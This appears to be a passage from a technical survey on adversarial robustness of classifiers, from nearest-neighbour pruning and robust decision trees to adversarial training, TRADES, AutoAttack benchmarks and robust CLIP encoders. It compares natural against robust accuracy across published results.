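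The remedy is to increase $k$ with the number of training examples $n$. If $k$ is at least of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, the vote is close to the true label probabilities at every point simultaneously, including any point the attacker might choose. The classifier then becomes as stable as the Bayes classifier. Ignoring the constant, 10,000 examples with 10 features require about 960 neighbours, and Wang and colleagues consider values of this order too high for practical use. In the location-dependent classifier of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, $k$ only needs to grow slightly faster than $\log n$.

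Wang and colleagues also propose keeping a single neighbour and cleaning the training set. They keep every example whose label matches a confident vote of its neighbours, if the votes at all training examples within a distance $r$ of it agree. They then remove as few of the other examples as possible so that no two remaining examples with different labels lie within $r$ of each other. With their settings and 2,000 examples, a vote is confident when at least 95% of 157 neighbours agree. The resulting classifier is stable where the Bayes classifier is, but the Bayes classifier can be fragile, as in the striped example.

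### Adversarial pruning

Adversarial pruning is meant to maximize robust accuracy instead. For a budget $r$, Yang and colleagues remove as few training examples as possible so that all remaining pairs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. They then train an ordinary classifier on the rest.

In an example with six training points on a line and a budget of 0.5, points with different labels must be at least 1 apart. The positive point at 1.2 is too close to the negative points at 1 and 2, and removing it resolves both conflicts.

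| Position | Label | Distance to a label change, before | Distance to a label change, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | negative | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | positive | 0.1 | removed, now misclassified |
| 2 | negative | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | positive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | positive | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On these six points, pruning lowers natural accuracy from 100% to 83.3% and raises robust accuracy from 50% to 83.3%, so the gain is twice the loss. If the label at 1.2 was a recording error, pruning also raises natural accuracy on new inputs, because the classifier no longer labels inputs between 1.1 and 1.6 as positive.

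No classifier could have more than 83.3% robust accuracy on these points. As in the optimal-transport bound, a classifier cannot withstand attacks of size $r$ on both of two points that have different labels and are less than $2r$ apart. Pruning keeps the largest set without such pairs, so the share of examples it keeps is an upper limit on robust training accuracy for every function class. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set quickly. With three or more, finding it is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

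The limits below follow from the sizes of the pruned training sets that Yang and colleagues report. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and compressed the digit images to 25 features. The half-moons data are two interlocking crescents with some noise.

| Dataset | Limit at $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | Limit at $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | Limit at $\ell_\infty$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 97.9% | 94.8% |
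| Digits, 1 or 7 | 100% | 85.6% | 52.1% |
| Half-moons | 85.1% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Diabetes | 94.2% | 66.7% | 65.1% |

About 65% of the diabetes records belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicts that class has about 65% robust accuracy at any budget. At a budget of 0.3, the best possible classifier's robust accuracy on the training records would be less than two percentage points higher.

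### Which methods become robust with more data

Nearest-neighbour classifiers need no pruning when the classes are separated. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, study classifiers that take a weighted vote of the training labels, where $w_i(x)$ is the weight of example $x_i$ at input $x$. On separated data, such a classifier approaches perfect natural and robust accuracy if, as the training set grows,

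$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le a}\;\sum_{i:\,\|x_i-x'\|>b} w_i(x')\Big] \to 0 \qquad \text{for all } 0<a<b.$$

For robustness, the weight a classifier gives to distant examples must vanish at every point the attacker can reach, whereas natural accuracy on separated data only requires it to vanish at the input itself. Nearest-neighbour classifiers meet the robustness condition whenever $k/n$ tends to zero, even with $k=1$.

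A kernel classifier gives every training example a weight that falls with distance, measured in units of a bandwidth that shrinks as the training set grows. It meets the condition if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance, as a Gaussian does. Suppose 10% of inputs are negative and lie at $-1$, and the rest are positive and lie at $1$. With weights that fall as the inverse square of the distance, the label changes only 0.5 from the negative inputs, because the positive examples outnumber the negative ones nine to one. An attack with a budget of 0.6 can therefore push the negative inputs across the boundary, which leaves robust accuracy at 90%. With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary moves towards the midpoint as the bandwidth shrinks, and robust accuracy reaches 100%. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrate the failure with a kernel that becomes flat, but with their numbers that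 kernel mislabels the rare class even without an attack.

Histogram classifiers can fail too. They keep halving the range of each feature until every cell contains few enough examples, then take a vote in each cell. Empty cells get a default label, here "negative". Suppose the two classes are equally common, with positive inputs spread evenly from 0 to 0.25 and negative ones from 0.5 to 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push all positive inputs above 0.15 into it. Natural accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is 80%, although a boundary in the middle of the gap would make both 100%. Changing the default to "positive" exposes negative inputs instead, and robust accuracy is then 90%.

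Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested one-nearest-neighbour and histogram classifiers on half-moons data without noise, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.1. As the training set grew, robust accuracy approached 100% for the nearest-neighbour classifier but 50% for the histogram. A plausible cause is that more data makes the histogram's cells smaller, which leaves more empty cells beside the positive inputs.

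When classes overlap, pruning followed by nearest neighbours, or by a kernel classifier whose kernel falls fast enough, provably converges to the highest possible robust accuracy. Like the other guarantees here, this one holds in the limit and doesn't specify how many examples are needed. On noisy half-moons at a perturbation budget of 0.09, the pruned one-neighbour classifier reached about 80% robust accuracy and the pruned histogram about 70%.

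### Robust splits in decision trees

A tree is fragile when many inputs lie close to one of its thresholds, because a small change to one feature can send an input into a different branch. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points. A split on one feature labels 80% of them correctly, but every point is so close to the threshold that an attacker can reduce accuracy to 0%. A split on the other feature is 70% accurate with or without the attack. Choosing the second split lowers natural accuracy by 10 points and raises robust accuracy by 70.

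Ordinary decision-tree training scores every possible split on the training examples and picks the best. Chen and colleagues instead compare splits by their worst score under attack. Only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can be moved across it, but $m$ such examples can be arranged in up to $2^m$ ways. For boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, they check only four of these arrangements.

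Suppose a threshold separates five negative examples on the left from five positive ones on the right, and two examples on each side lie within $\varepsilon$ of it.

| Attacker's move | Errors out of ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| All four examples end up on the left | 2 |
| All four end up on the right | 2 |
| The two pairs swap sides | 4 |

The robust method scores the first split by its worst-case accuracy, 60%. A second split with one error and no examples near its threshold would score 90%, so the robust method chooses the second split, while ordinary training chooses the first.

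Scoring four arrangements adds little to the training time. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), the method has the same computational complexity as ordinary boosting. *Treant* (2019) instead picks the split that minimises the loss under attack. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) also tracks the examples that could fall on either side of each split, so that later splits can allow for them.

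### When a small tree is enough

Separated data always allow an accurate and stable tree, but it may be very large. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, consider $d$ features between −1 and 1, with examples of different classes at least $2r$ apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They divide each feature's range into bins about $r$ wide and prove that a tree with at most $6d/r$ questions on any path can label every training example correctly. If each cell of the resulting grid is given the label of the training example nearest its centre, the tree still classifies every training example correctly after any change smaller than $r/2$. With ten features and $r = 0.5$, the grid has about a million cells.

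Some separated data require a tree of exponential size. Suppose each of $d$ features is −1 or 1, and the label depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even. The classes are 2 apart, yet a tree that beats guessing by $\gamma$ must have size at least $\gamma 2^d$. With 30 features, a tree needs more than 100 million nodes to reach 60% accuracy. A network with about one hidden unit per feature could compute the label by rounding the features and counting the positive ones.

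Small robust classifiers do exist if a linear function separates the classes with a margin $\gamma$. This means there are weights $w$, with absolute values that sum to 1, such that $y\,w^\top x \ge \gamma$ for every input. Assume the weights are positive, which reversing some features can ensure. Then at least one rule of the form "positive if $x_i \ge \theta$" is noticeably better than guessing:

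1. Pick feature $i$ with probability $w_i$ and a threshold $\theta$ evenly between −1 and 1.
2. The rule answers "positive" with probability $(1+w^\top x)/2$, so it is right with probability $(1+y\,w^\top x)/2$, which is at least $\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{2}$.
3. This holds for every input, so some single rule must do at least as well on average.

Boosting combines such rules into a majority vote. About $\gamma^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$ rules are enough for an error of $\delta$, however many features there are. To make the vote robust, Moshkovitz and colleagues first shift the training examples, lowering every feature of each positive example and raising every feature of each negative one by $\tau$. Raising a feature can only add votes for "positive", so this shift is the worst attack of $\ell_\infty$ size at most $\tau$. A vote that is correct on a shifted example is therefore correct under every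 such attack. Setting $\tau = \gamma/2$ halves the margin, so the vote needs about four times as many rules.

The guaranteed radius is tiny on real data. Removing the examples that prevented linear separation left a margin of 0.0003 on the breast cancer dataset, which guarantees a radius of 0.00015. The measured average distance to an adversarial example was 0.27.

### Stability gained on tabular data

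Most of these experiments report the average distance to an adversarial example instead of robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The last column below therefore gives the $\ell_\infty$ distance gained per point of natural accuracy lost, with features scaled from 0 to 1. All distances come from an exact attack. The one-neighbour results are from Yang and colleagues, and the tree results are from Chen and colleagues. The cod-rna dataset describes RNA sequences.

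| Dataset and defence | Natural accuracy, ordinary | Natural accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust | Distance gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, one neighbour, pruned at 0.1 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.058 | 0.151 | 0.19 |
| Half-moons, one neighbour, pruned at 0.3 | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 | 0.013 |
| Diabetes, one neighbour, pruned at 0.3 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 | 0.037 |
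| Breast cancer, one neighbour, pruned at 0.3 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 | no loss |
| Diabetes, single tree, robust splits | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 | 0.024 |
| Diabetes, 20 boosted trees, robust splits | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 | no loss |
| cod-rna, 80 boosted trees, robust splits | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Digits, 2 or 6, 1,000 boosted trees, robust splits | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 | 2.5 |

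On half-moons, pruning at radius 0.1 produces almost all of the gain in distance. Increasing the radius to 0.3 lowers accuracy by another 7.5 points and adds only 0.010 to the distance. The pruned diabetes classifier has nearly the same accuracy as one that ignores its input, which is probably why it is so stable. The averages also include only correctly classified inputs, so a classifier that misclassifies the inputs near its boundary can appear more stable. The test sets for half-moons and diabetes have at most 200 inputs, so differences of a point or two in natural accuracy may be due to chance.

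When every feature is 0 or 1, a decision tree puts each threshold at 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.5 affects its answer. On the adult income dataset, Moshkovitz and colleagues report 83% natural accuracy for an ordinary tree, which is therefore also its certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.49. A linear scoring rule had 82% natural accuracy and an average distance of 0.12, so at most about a quarter of its correct answers can stay correct at that budget, which limits its robust accuracy to about 21%. The tree's robust accuracy is at least 62 points higher than the linear rule's, with no loss of natural accuracy, for the same reason that rounding helps in Nakkiran's task. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can turn a "no" into a "yes", because that is a change of 1.

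### Training tree ensembles on adversarial examples

Adding adversarial examples to the training set is less reliable for nearest-neighbour classifiers and trees than for neural networks. Yang and colleagues found that it made the one-neighbour classifier less stable on eight of nine datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest that it is less reliable for boosted trees because each round adds a tree trained on new adversarial examples but leaves the earlier, fragile trees unchanged. Robust splitting, by contrast, applies from the first tree onwards.

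*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports mixed results from adversarially training tree ensembles on phishing and network-intrusion data. Each ensemble was trained, then retrained on the original data plus adversarial examples equal to 25% of the training set, generated at a budget of 0.3. The Square attack used to generate them searches at random and uses only the model's output scores. After retraining, XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, had 32% accuracy at a budget of 0.167, where its accuracy had previously collapsed. At 0.3 its accuracy was 7%, worse than always predicting the more common class if there are two classes. On the phishing data, the same procedure made a random forest, which combines many separately trained trees, less robust at moderate budgets.

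Measured robustness also depends on the attack here. ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the scores, almost always failed against the original XGBoost model. A tree's score is constant within each region, so the estimated gradient is usually zero even when a nearby input has a different label.

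## Measured accuracy cost of adversarial training

Retraining on adversarial examples gives mixed results for tree ensembles. It is the most widely studied defence for neural networks, and researchers have published hundreds of adversarially trained image classifiers. Their papers usually report natural and robust accuracy but omit the natural accuracy of a comparable ordinary network, so it is hard to tell how much natural accuracy was lost.

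### The training loop

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging nearby image that a short attack can find. In the usual version, one training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point close by.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each colour value, and shift every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
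3. If a value now differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The attack in steps 2 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and PGD-20 is the version with 20 repetitions. The network changes after every batch, so the attack has to start again each time. With ten repetitions, each training step needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. Zhang and colleagues say this training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

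### TRADES and its weight

Standard adversarial training uses only the altered images, so the designer controls the balance between accuracy and stability mainly through the budget. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has a separate setting for it. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the output on an image and the output on its altered copy, whether or not either is correct. The two terms correspond to natural error and boundary error. In the striped example, a very small weight $1/\lambda$ leads to the Bayes classifier and a very large one to the constant classifier.

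The attack in TRADES searches for the altered image whose output differs most from the original's. This difference is smallest at the original image, where its gradient is zero, so the search must start from a slightly disturbed copy. The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the label $y$, which makes TRADES easy to combine with unlabelled images, as in robust self-training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten weights, seven of which appear below. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.031, about 8/255, and the attack was PGD-20. They did not report results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, so the ratios are calculated from the 93.02% natural accuracy that Bunzel lists for one, with its robust accuracy assumed to be zero.

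| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio against the baseline | Ratio against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 15.5 | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 4.5 | 0.3 |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a steadily larger loss of natural accuracy. Raising the weight from 4 to 5 reduces total mistakes only if attackers alter more than three quarters of all inputs. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, going from the smallest weight to the largest lowered natural accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

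On a larger network with 95.29% natural accuracy after ordinary training, TRADES with weight 1 reached 88.64% natural and 49.14% robust accuracy, better on both than standard adversarial training (87.30% and 47.04%). Later comparisons are less favourable to TRADES. For *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues retrained both methods and tested them with a stronger attack. On a wide residual network, TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than standard adversarial training but 2.1 points less natural accuracy. This looks like a move along the same trade-off curve, towards lower natural accuracy.

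### How the attack changes the score

Zhang and colleagues tested the larger network, trained with weight 6, against several attacks at the same budget. Its accuracy was 56.43% against a 1,000-step gradient attack, 61.38% against DeepFool and 81.24% against C&W. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy at that budget, so only the lowest is informative.

AutoAttack, the suite that Bai and colleagues adapted to their mixture, makes such scores easier to compare. It combines two gradient attacks that set their own step sizes, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and the random Square attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. The suite has no settings to tune, so a defender cannot weaken it through poor tuning.

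A defence can look much better under PGD than under AutoAttack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a module that rescales a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the module raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 49.12% to 58.66% under PGD-20, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Natural accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. For each point of natural accuracy lost, the module gained about 14 points under PGD-20 and 4.5 under AutoAttack. Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.9 and 2.2 points respectively, but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.9 and 0.6 points.

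AutoAttack can also miss successful perturbations, so RobustBench lists the best-known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. On CIFAR-100, the better-adapted attack on MeanSparse moved it from first place to second, behind the network it was built from. The best-known accuracy is the same as the AutoAttack score for 34 of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries, though this may only mean that nobody has tried stronger attacks on those models.

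### VanillaBench: 186 models against ordinary baselines

Bunzel took all the adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed in four settings: two for CIFAR-10 (98 and 20 models), one for CIFAR-100 (38) and one for ImageNet (30). The next table uses the averages from the introduction to give the ratio of robust accuracy gained to natural accuracy lost. The matched baseline is the robust models' mean natural accuracy plus the mean natural accuracy they lost relative to ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. The ratios assume that all baselines have zero robust accuracy.

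| Setting | Natural accuracy, matched baseline | Natural accuracy, robust models | Robust accuracy | Ratio, matched baseline | Ratio, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 95.1% | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.3% | 91.79% | 76.36% | 21.8 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.1% | 66.61% | 32.12% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 81.6% | 73.12% | 46.69% | 5.5 | 2.6 |

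Assuming that the baseline has zero robust accuracy is safe for the $\ell_\infty$ settings, where the accurate networks that Bai and colleagues tested all scored 0.00%. In the $\ell_2$ setting, each percentage point of robust accuracy in the baseline would lower the ratio of 21.8 by about 0.3.

These ratios do not rank the four tasks by how well adversarial training works on them, because the attacks and datasets differ. The ratio of 21.8 is high largely because an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows only a weak attack, so a network keeps more of its accuracy under attack and loses less natural accuracy in training. The ImageNet budget is half the $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR. Only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a norm, a budget and an image size. The much lower ratio on CIFAR-100 probably has to do with its 100 classes, which have 500 training images each, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10.

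Part of the reported loss on CIFAR-100 comes from an error in the baseline. The largest matched loss, 34.48 points, is for a WideResNet-70-16, a wide residual network with 70 layers. RobustBench lists its natural accuracy as 60.86%, so the baseline must have been 95.34%. That is the accuracy of a related network on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary wide residual network in the same study reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Bunzel also reports a loss of 20.21 points for the MeanSparse model, which implies the same wrong baseline. For the ten CIFAR-100 models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy, the mean loss is 13.96 points. If their robust accuracy is typical, the ratio rises from 1.8 to about 2.3.

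Some baselines instead understate the accuracy that ordinary training can reach. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracies of networks trained with the original published recipes, although improved recipes exist. On CIFAR-100, the accurate network in Bai and colleagues' mixture reached 91.38%, over ten points more than the wide residual network. An organisation that could deploy a well-trained ordinary model would therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a robust one than the matched comparison suggests.

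Some captions and passages in VanillaBench also contradict its tables. One caption puts the natural accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The ImageNet reference line in the figures is at 93.58%, which is higher than the accuracy of the best ordinary model in the tables. VanillaBench attributes the smallest ImageNet loss to a single adversarially trained network, but that loss implies a natural accuracy of 81.48%, which is the accuracy of the MixedNUTS mixture. The ratios here are based on the tables.

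The averages combine models from 2018 to 2024, and the later ones are better. On ImageNet, the mean natural accuracy of robust models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024. On CIFAR-10, in the $\ell_\infty$ setting, it rose from 84.56% to 91.42%, while the best ordinary model stayed at 99.50%. The four models with the highest AutoAttack scores, all versions of MeanSparse, show how much the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness had improved by 2024.

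| Setting | Natural accuracy, best ordinary model | Natural accuracy, robust model | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 42.25% | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 5.1 |

These ratios are roughly two to three times those of the average model against the same baselines. The CIFAR-100 figure is the best-known robust accuracy, and the others are AutoAttack scores. If the better-adapted attack also lowered the AutoAttack scores by 2.5 points, the ratios would change by less than a tenth.

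### Synthetic images and larger networks

More training images and larger networks account for much of this progress, and the CIFAR-100 list on RobustBench allows a fairly clean comparison. Several of its entries use images from a generative model as well as the 50,000 training photographs. In a name such as WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. The perturbation budget is $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, and the ratios are relative to the best ordinary model, which has 96.08% natural accuracy.

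| Network | Synthetic images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 56.87% | 28.50% | 0.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 62.41% | 32.06% | 1.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 60.86% | 30.03% | 0.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 63.56% | 34.64% | 1.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 72.58% | 38.77% | 1.6 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2.0 |

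Natural and robust accuracy rise together here, unlike in the TRADES sweep. The three networks trained with one million synthetic images come from the same paper, so the differences between them are due mainly to size. With 50 million images instead of one million, the largest network gained 11.7 points of natural accuracy and 8.0 points of robust accuracy. The later paper, which used the 50 million images, also used a better generative model, so the number of images may not explain the whole gain.

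Both effects agree with the theory that stable fits need large function classes and that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. They also mean that much of the loss measured in older models came from the learning term and the function class rather than from the distribution.

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. XCiT, a type of vision transformer, used extra data and reached 70.76% natural and 35.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, well above the WideResNet-70-16 trained without synthetic images. When the WideResNet-70-16 also used extra data, it reached 69.15% natural and 36.88% robust accuracy, close to XCiT.

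Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how far this kind of scaling can go on CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of synthetic data but levels off near 90%. Better synthetic images also make training more efficient, while poor ones limit the gains from scaling. The ceiling is about 15 points above the best model in VanillaBench. It exists partly because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that people mislabel it too, an effect that Tramèr and colleagues measured on MNIST. The 90% figure was extrapolated from trained networks, so a different kind of training could shift it.

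Scaling up ordinary training is associated with better robustness to visible changes such as geometric masks, blur and artistic styles. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attacks using these changes succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points less often for each tenfold increase in model size. The figure for data is not adjusted for model size, and models trained on more data also tend to be larger. None of these attacks uses gradients or has a perturbation budget, and a model that does well on them can still fail completely under AutoAttack.

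### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining on ordinary images gives a network high natural accuracy, but adversarial fine-tuning removes much of it. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from a vision transformer (ViT-B) with 85 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tune either all the weights or a small share of them. They choose this share by running one pass of adversarial training and picking the 5% of main-layer weights to which the loss is most sensitive, which make up 3.6% of the whole network. The results below are for AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, under which the pretrained network scored 0.00% on every dataset.

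| Dataset and training | Natural accuracy, ordinary | Natural accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all weights | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, selected weights | 96.26% | 82.55% | 41.61% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, all weights, TRADES | 96.26% | 86.24% | 41.38% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, selected weights, TRADES | 96.26% | 87.00% | 41.04% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, all weights | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% | 1.0 |
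| Tiny ImageNet, all weights | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% | 0.7 |

With standard adversarial training, restricting the update lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only half a point. With TRADES, it slightly raises natural accuracy and slightly lowers robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the restricted version's good robustness to less overfitting. They also showed that robust networks depend heavily on the selected weights. Setting the most sensitive 5% to zero in a fully trained robust network reduced its accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while removing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Natural accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network also relies on these weights for ordinary images.

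All the CIFAR-10 networks in this table are less robust than a much smaller ResNet-18 trained from scratch, which reached 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Robust Alignment*. The high natural accuracy of the starting point did not carry over. But these results come from only one setting, 40 passes of fine-tuning on tiny images, and the image encoders discussed below give a better result.

### Small gains from new training methods

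*Robust Alignment* changes how the training attack treats images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues identified the correctly classified training images that the network would misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Training on these images with only the smaller perturbation raised the network's natural accuracy and hardly changed its robustness. Reducing the perturbation for the other images made the network much less robust. The rule is a rough version of Chowdhury and Urner's location-dependent radii, with two sizes instead of a continuous range.

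The RAAT method also takes two cropped or otherwise varied copies of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. It trains the network to give the blend an output that lies between its outputs for the two unattacked copies, in the same proportion as the blend. This lets the network's output change gradually with the input, as long as the label stays the same.

The baselines in the next table are Bunzel's figures for ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the budget is $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 with AutoAttack.

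| CIFAR-10 network and training | Natural accuracy, ordinary | Natural accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.02% | 82.92% | 46.74% | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 93.02% | 79.67% | 47.62% | 3.6 |
| ResNet-18, RAAT | 93.02% | 83.69% | 47.94% | 5.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 96.00% | 87.49% | 50.96% | 6.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10, RAAT | 96.00% | 87.54% | 51.76% | 6.1 |

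RAAT improves both natural and robust accuracy, but by about a point or less. Wang and colleagues added it to a stronger existing method and compared the combination with eleven other methods. It beat the most recent of them by 0.5 points in natural accuracy and 0.9 points in robust accuracy. Synthetic images have brought gains roughly ten times as large, though on CIFAR-100. Designers who can't change their dataset or network can still use the newer methods, and others could combine them with synthetic images.

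### Robust encoders for images and text

Many systems now share a single pretrained image encoder. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from captioned images on the web to turn a picture and a matching phrase into similar vectors, called embeddings. It can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images into categories it never trained on. To do this, it compares a picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". An attack on the encoder, or any accuracy lost in making it stable, affects every system that uses it.

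FARE, a method from 2024, fine-tunes the encoder without labels. It minimises the largest distance between the embedding of an attacked image and the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the unaltered one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that natural accuracy dropped sharply early in this training, especially at large budgets. They add the constraint that the embedding of an unaltered image must stay close to the original one:

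$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

A small second network sets a penalty for each image and increases it when the encoder breaks the limit. Raising $\rho$ increases robustness and lowers natural accuracy, so $\rho$ has a similar role to the weight in TRADES.

The next table gives average accuracies over 13 zero-shot datasets for a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. The number after each method is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255, and the ratios in brackets are relative to the original CLIP. Khodabandeh and colleagues used only the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, so the full suite might lower the robust accuracies somewhat.

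| Encoder | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 54.1% | 39.4% (4.0) | 26.7% (2.7) | 9.4% (0.9) |
| LORE, 2 | 57.0% | 42.5% (6.1) | 29.6% (4.2) | 10.8% (1.5) |
| FARE, 4 | 44.7% | 37.2% (1.9) | 30.1% (1.6) | 18.2% (0.9) |
| LORE, 4 | 50.2% | 42.2% (3.1) | 35.0% (2.5) | 22.5% (1.6) |

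In most rows, the ratio falls by half or more as the test budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255, even though each row describes one encoder with a fixed loss of natural accuracy. The best training budget also depends on the attack. Against perturbations of 1/255, training for 4/255 reduces natural accuracy without improving robustness.

LORE does better than FARE in every column, although its constraint allows fewer encoders. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the constraint can raise the minimum achievable adversarial loss. LORE's better results suggest that FARE's training ends in a poor solution and that the constraint helps LORE avoid one.

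The averages hide large differences between datasets. For LORE trained at 4/255, natural accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.4% on STL-10, which contains everyday objects and animals, but from 46.1% to 17.7% on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Fine-tuning on ImageNet apparently preserves what the encoder learned about ImageNet-like images and damages the rest. On PCAM, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, natural accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, yet robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 48.4%. An encoder that gives nearly every image the same answer would produce these numbers. PCAM contributes 3.7 of the 22.5 points of average robust accuracy.

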